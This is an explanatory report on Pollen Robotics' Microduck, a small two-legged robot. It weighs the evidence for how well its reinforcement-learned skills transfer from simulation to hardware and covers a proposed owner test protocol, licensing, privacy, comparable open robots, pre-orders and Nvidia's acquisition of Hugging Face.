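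HannesVonEssen reports the test of his running policy well, giving speed alongside survival for each set of conditions so that a policy can't score well by standing still. In simulation, his policy averaged 1.65 metres per second, about four times the normal walking speed, and 4 of 512 robots fell. The 95% confidence interval for the fall rate is 0.3 to 2.0%, much narrower than in the rough-ground test. However, each run lasted only ten seconds. If the risk of falling stayed constant, nearly 5% of the robots would fall within a minute.

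### What the real robot has done on camera

Pollen has demonstrated the physical robot mainly through short videos. The launch videos show it picking up a dirty sock, skating, and recovering from falls and pushes, according to Axios' *Hugging Face debuts "Microduck," a $399 robot* (2026). A clip in the Pollen Robotics launch post shows the simulated and real robots side by side, performing the same learned behaviour.

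That clip is the most direct public evidence that a policy can transfer from the simulated twin to the hardware. Viewers can compare the two robots' timing and movement. But the clip shows only one behaviour and can't show how often the real robot matches the simulated one.

The videos show that Microduck can physically do these things, which no one has shown for the rough-ground policies. They don't show how reliably it does them, because a good video needs only one successful attempt. If a behaviour works 10% of the time and the team films 20 attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

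Press coverage adds little independent evidence. The reviewer in TechRadar's *Forget Disney’s BDX Droid* was particularly impressed by the robot standing up after a fall, but was judging from the teaser videos. New Atlas' *Adorable waddling robot can pick up stuff and learn new tricks* names Pollen as its source and describes no test of its own. Popular Science calls the robot's uses "pretty limited" for now, also citing promotional videos.

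By early December 2026, there seemed to be no hands-on reviews, owner reports or published success rates for any skill on the physical robot. This isn't very surprising, since Pollen was aiming to start deliveries before Christmas, but the company has had working robots since at least August and could have published its own measurements.

### A test on the real robot

An owner could fill this gap without a laboratory by measuring the most important success rates with a tape measure, a phone camera and some wood for a ramp.

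| Skill | One trial | Success | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Command 0.3 m/s over a 2 m course on a hard floor | Reaches the end without falling | 50 |
| Rough ground | Cross a 9° ramp and a strip of 1.3 cm rubble | Reaches the end without falling | 100 for each policy |
| Getting up | Lay the robot on its front, back, left or right side, with its joints in a random pose | Gets up within 20 seconds and stands for 5 | 50 for each position |
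| Kicking | Place the ball just in front of the foot | Ball rolls forward and the robot stays up | 50 |

Fifty trials are enough for a useful estimate of a success rate. If the robot gets up 45 times out of 50, the 95% confidence interval is 79 to 96%. Comparing two policies takes more trials. If alpha_walking and rough-walk-e each fell as often on the real robot as in simulation, a little under 100 trials of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

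On rough ground, the robot must reach the end to succeed, so stalling counts as a failure. The tester should record falls and stalls separately because they call for different corrections to the training. On the flat course, the tester can also use the phone's video to measure speed. A robot commanded to walk at 0.3 metres per second should cover 2 metres in 6.7 seconds, but would take about 13 seconds at half that speed.

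Servos warm up and batteries run down during a long session, so someone who tests alpha_walking all morning and rough-walk-e all afternoon might mistake these effects for a difference between the policies. It would be better to switch policies every few trials, in random order, and note the voltage and servo temperature each time. At half a minute for most trials and 40 seconds for getting up, the whole programme would take nearly five hours and about five battery charges.

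One owner's results would describe only one robot, so several owners should run the same trials, or Pollen could test a few robots from the production line. Whoever runs the trials should also publish the exact policy file and software version, and repeat the trials on the simulated twin. If, for example, the twin got up from its back in 98% of attempts and the real robots in 70%, Pollen would know that the problem lies mostly in the transfer to hardware, and owners would know how far to trust a fall rate measured only in simulation.

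## Limits, openness and comparable robots

Even if the real robots move as well as the simulated ones, Microduck's strength, battery and software will limit what owners can do with it.

### Payload, battery and autonomy

Santiago Pavon of Pollen Robotics says the beak can lift up to 100 g, which is about an eighth of the robot's weight. He accepts that grasping will stay limited on a machine this size, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is selling a $399 robot duck with open-source software*. Socks and marker pens, which appear in the launch videos, are light enough to lift. Many phones weigh nearly twice the limit, and a full 330 ml can of drink weighs more than three times the limit.

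The battery stores about 19 watt-hours, so a robot that empties it in an hour uses 19 watts on average. In RemiFabre's simulations, the motors needed only about 1 watt to walk on flat ground. The processor, the sensors and losses in the servos presumably account for most of the rest. If so, a more efficient gait would add little to the running time. At the normal top speed of 0.4 metres per second, the robot would cover 1.4 km in an hour. Pollen's $39 charger pack includes two spare batteries, which would extend the running time to about three hours if someone swaps them.

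Out of the box, the robot can follow a laser dot or start an action when it detects an NFC tag, a small chip that an antenna reads at very short range. It has no goals beyond such reactions. Pavon told reporters that "adding purpose and autonomy" was still in progress and that Pollen expected the community to contribute. The Next Web reports that Pollen wants owners to build features including speech recognition, navigation, grasping, and simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while tracking its own position on it.

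SLAM will be difficult with these sensors. The depth sensor returns only 64 distances at a time. If its view is 45° wide, each of its eight columns covers about 10 cm one metre away, so a chair leg 3 cm wide fills less than a third of a column. A program also has to estimate how far the robot has walked. If the estimate is 5% too high, the robot's estimated position will be off by half a metre after 10 metres, unless the program corrects the error with the camera.

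The robot's 1 GB of memory limits speech and planning. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up half of it, and the other programs need memory too. Most owners who want conversation or elaborate plans will probably run the model on another computer and send commands to the robot over Wi-Fi.

The Next Web criticises Pollen Robotics for asking for help instead of promising a roadmap, and calls this a bet on a user base that doesn't exist yet. In its launch post, Pollen concedes that Microduck "will not solve every hard problem in robotics". The company instead aims to make some of those problems easier to approach and to give more people a practical way to learn how a skill moves from simulation to a physical robot.

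That answer is reasonable for developers, but it will be less satisfying for someone who saw the sock video and expected a robot that could tidy a bedroom. People outside Pollen have already published a running gait, a bow and a beak throw, which are early signs of the community the company is counting on. These are movements, though, and navigation is a different kind of work. So far, quackd, an unofficial tool that lets a language model choose skills, comes closest to giving the robot a purpose, and it has run only in simulation.

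Developers who start early may have to redo some of their work. At the end of August, the documentation described the design planned for the first retail version, while the software in the repository was an experimental prototype that Pollen expected to rewrite (Šrámek, 2026, *Tahle malá kachna pobláznila svět. Vtipně zpřístupňuje pokročilé technologie veřejnosti*).

### What owners may change, repair and copy

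Pollen Robotics calls Microduck an "open-source biped" on its product page, but asks journalists in its press kit not to describe it as open-source hardware. Both descriptions make sense because different parts of the robot have different licensing terms.

| Part | Terms | Change | Repair | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot software, simulation and training code | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Owners can fix bugs themselves | Yes, even for sale |
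| 3D model files | Non-commercial licence | Yes, for non-commercial use | Files can guide the drawing of a new part | Not for sale |
| Mechanical and electronic designs | Unpublished | Only by altering a robot directly | Pollen sells motors, cables and screws | No design files to copy |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence, so a company could put Pollen's walking code into its own robot, sell that robot and keep its changes secret. Anyone who passes the code on has to include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. Contributors also license any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. The licence doesn't cover trademarks, so it doesn't give a company that reuses the code the right to call its product Microduck.

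The 3D model files contain the shapes of the robot's parts. A teacher could use them in a free course, and an owner could alter them to simulate a robot with longer feet. A business would need Pollen's permission to sell longer feet based on those files.

A stripped servo is fairly easy to replace because the XL330 is a standard part, and Pollen's $119 developer pack contains three spare motors. The pack also includes two batteries and a charger, which Pollen sells separately for $39, so the motors cost at most about $27 each. At that price, fifteen would cost $400, about as much as the whole robot, which makes it hard for a hobbyist to build a cheaper copy. A cracked shell is harder to replace because the published shapes lack details such as screw threads, though an owner can measure the shell and draw a new one. If the main circuit board fails, most owners will need to get another from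 Pollen.

Microduck's hardware is more closed than that of its predecessor. A Pollen representative told The Register that the company had no plans to open it. The Next Web suggests that Pollen uses the same arrangement for Reachy Mini, but according to that robot's software repository, its hardware design files carry a Creative Commons licence. People may copy and adapt the files for non-commercial purposes if they credit Pollen and share their versions on the same terms.

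Keeping the designs private doesn't stop imitators. On 31 August, four days after the launch, Andrea Esposito announced a clone called Macroduck, claimed to have reverse-engineered Microduck in one day, and promised delivery in about four weeks. At that point, the public could see only an Onshape drawing of the assembled parts, and Šrámek considered the project more of a promise until photographs of a working robot appeared. A clone can legally run Pollen's software under Apache 2.0, but its maker has to design the body and electronics independently.

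### A camera and microphones at home

Microduck has a camera and microphones, and Pollen's photographs show it in a bedroom and a child's playroom. An indicator modelled on the REC lights of old camcorders shows when the camera is in use. Pollen mentions no such indicator for the microphones in its press kit.

The protection the light gives depends partly on its wiring. If the camera's power supply also feeds the light, software can't turn on the camera without the light, but if a program controls the light, a different program could leave it off. The light also fails if someone covers it, as people learned to do on Meta's smart glasses, and it can't warn anyone who is facing the other way.

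Delangue has argued that robots running open models are better than "a black box system" controlled by a few organisations. Readable code helps because a researcher who suspects the robot is sending out pictures can look for the instructions that do it. But most owners will never read the code, and those who do can't be sure it matches what is running on their robot unless they build and install it themselves. Owners can also add applications with access to the camera and microphones, and each application's developer decides what happens to the data. An hour of speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second takes only 7 MB, which few people would notice in their home internet traffic.

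A shared policy is much less risky than a shared application because its network never handles images or sound. Unlike most shared skills, the beak throw needs a modified version of the robot's software. Nothing suggests that this version does anything improper, but an owner who installs it has to trust its developer with the whole robot.

Owners who want more certainty can keep the robot off the internet. Circuit Digest's *This MicroDuck Robot Based on an RK3566 Has No Arms* reports that it works completely offline and that connecting to Hugging Face's servers is optional. An offline robot loses any feature that relies on a remote model, and many owners will probably use remote models to add speech or planning.

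According to Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini*, Pollen's earlier robot doesn't store, transmit or process personal data by default, and neither Hugging Face nor Pollen collects user data from it. Microduck's product page and press kit contain no such promise. Pollen could easily add one before the first robots ship if the software already works that way.

### Is it the first of its kind?

Delangue told Fried that Microduck is the first affordable AI robot that people can teach through reinforcement learning. The best counterexample to this claim comes from one of Microduck's developers.

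Antoine Pirrone's Open Duck Mini is a small walking robot with a published design. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Open Duck Mini*, its code repository dates from May 2024, more than two years before Microduck's launch, and describes the project as "a mini version of the BDX droid". The second version is about 42 cm tall and runs on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a very cheap single-board computer. Its parts are meant to cost less than $400 in total. Šrámek notes that Pirrone is also on Microduck's core team. The repository's owner has the username apirrone, and the basketball_walk policy for Microduck was published under the same username.

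The BDX droids are two-legged characters that Disney developed for its theme parks. They are about 66 cm tall and weigh around 15 kg. Besides looking like Microduck, they have as many joints in the legs, neck and head, and they also learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. TechRadar reports that there are no plans to bring the BDX to consumers.

Three other open projects are comparable to Microduck. Microban is the closest to it in size and uses the same servo library. ToddlerBot, from Stanford University, and Berkeley Humanoid Lite, from the University of California, Berkeley, are larger research robots with arms, both released in 2025.

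| Robot | Height | How to get one | Hardware designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microduck | 25 cm | Buy it assembled for $399 | Closed |
| Open Duck Mini v2 | 42 cm | Build it from parts for under $400 | Open |
| Microban | 30 cm | Build it | Open |
| ToddlerBot | 56 cm | Build it from parts for under $6,000 | Open |
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | About 80 cm | Build it from parts for under $5,000 | Open |
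| Disney BDX | 66 cm | Not for sale | Closed |

Taken literally, Delangue's claim is wrong, because Open Duck Mini is affordable and people can train it with reinforcement learning. But its builders have to print the parts, buy and wire the electronics, and assemble everything before training it. Microduck's $399 price covers an assembled robot with a battery, a game controller and working skills. Microduck may well be the first two-legged robot at this price to come assembled and with supported training tools, which is a narrower claim and much easier to defend.

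Microduck's main advantage over the two university robots is its price. For the cost of ToddlerBot's parts, a school could buy 15 Microducks and let a whole class train at once. But Microduck has no arms, which rules out most research on handling objects. Users also aren't free to redesign its body, which matters to a laboratory that wants to try a different foot or a stronger knee.

The other robots have a longer public record than Microduck of transferring skills from simulation to hardware. Disney's droids have walked among visitors at its parks, where the company can't keep filming until an attempt succeeds, although trained operators accompany them. ToddlerBot and Berkeley Humanoid Lite both walked using policies that needed no further training on the physical robot, according to their developers. Someone outside the ToddlerBot team also built a second robot from the instructions, which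 is good evidence that the design doesn't depend on one carefully tuned machine. Open Duck Mini has walked in its builders' videos. The public evidence for Microduck is still Pollen's own clips. A fair ranking would require testing every robot on the same course with the same commands, scaled to its size.

Pirrone's involvement in two of these projects makes it more believable that Microduck's training method works on hardware. The team had already taken a similar robot through the same cycle and faced many of the same difficulties, so it didn't have to discover all of them while developing a product with a delivery date.

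### Orders and deliveries

Demand was higher than Pollen Robotics seems to have expected. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, announced that Pollen had passed $1 million in pre-orders after about six hours and $2.6 million after 24. Mugglehead reported more than 7,200 robots sold within two days, which is consistent with Wolf's figures, since 7,200 robots at $399 come to $2.9 million. Those 7,200 sales are over a third of the 20,000 that Delangue gave as the record for a robot, and about 14% of the 50,000 he would consider a great success. Orders probably slowed after the first rush, so two days of sales are a poor guide to the final number.

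By early September, the order page no longer guaranteed new buyers delivery by Christmas. It listed an estimated wait of four to six months, with robots shipped in order of purchase. Someone who ordered then should expect a Microduck between January and March 2027.

Pollen Robotics' *Shipping policy* (2026), last updated on 29 October, still lists Microduck as a pre-order and keeps the target of first deliveries before Christmas. Parcels take three to eight business days after leaving the warehouse, so a robot that ships by 14 December should arrive by Christmas Eve. As of early December, there were no public reports of a customer receiving one.

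The final price depends on where the buyer lives. Pollen's store lists the robot at €340 in the euro area, or €408 with 20% French VAT, before shipping. European orders ship from a warehouse in France and North American orders from the United States, but the robots originate in China, so American buyers may also pay import duties. Buyers in Britain, Switzerland and Norway may owe import VAT and duties on delivery. The store also takes orders from Japan and South Korea. Šrámek identifies microduck.net as the site of an unofficial cryptocurrency token with no connection to the robot.

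### The Nvidia purchase

If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face closes in 2027 as planned, Nvidia will also own Pollen. In the announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and that developers wouldn't need Nvidia's computing hardware to build on it or deploy through it. He didn't mention Pollen or its robots. Pavon answered The Register's questions about Microduck but not about the sale. Before the announcement, Delangue told Fried he thought Hugging Face could achieve its mission alone or as part of a larger company.

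Huang's promise about hardware makes little difference to Microduck's training, which already depends on Nvidia graphics cards for its speed. Nvidia engineers also help to develop MuJoCo Warp, the simulator used for the training. The company therefore has some reason to want a cheap robot that introduces students to its tools. But it could equally decide that a toy-sized robot is a distraction, since even 50,000 sales would bring in only about $20 million, or 0.15% of what Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face.

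If Nvidia lost interest in Microduck, the community could still maintain the code that Pollen has already released, because its Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable. Nvidia could still publish later versions on different terms or stop development. Owners depend on Pollen for official updates, which arrive over the internet with a digital signature that proves their origin. Gear Live reports that owners can return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble. Physical parts would be a bigger problem than software. Owners could still buy XL330 servos from other shops, but without the design files, nobody outside the company could easily produce a new circuit board.
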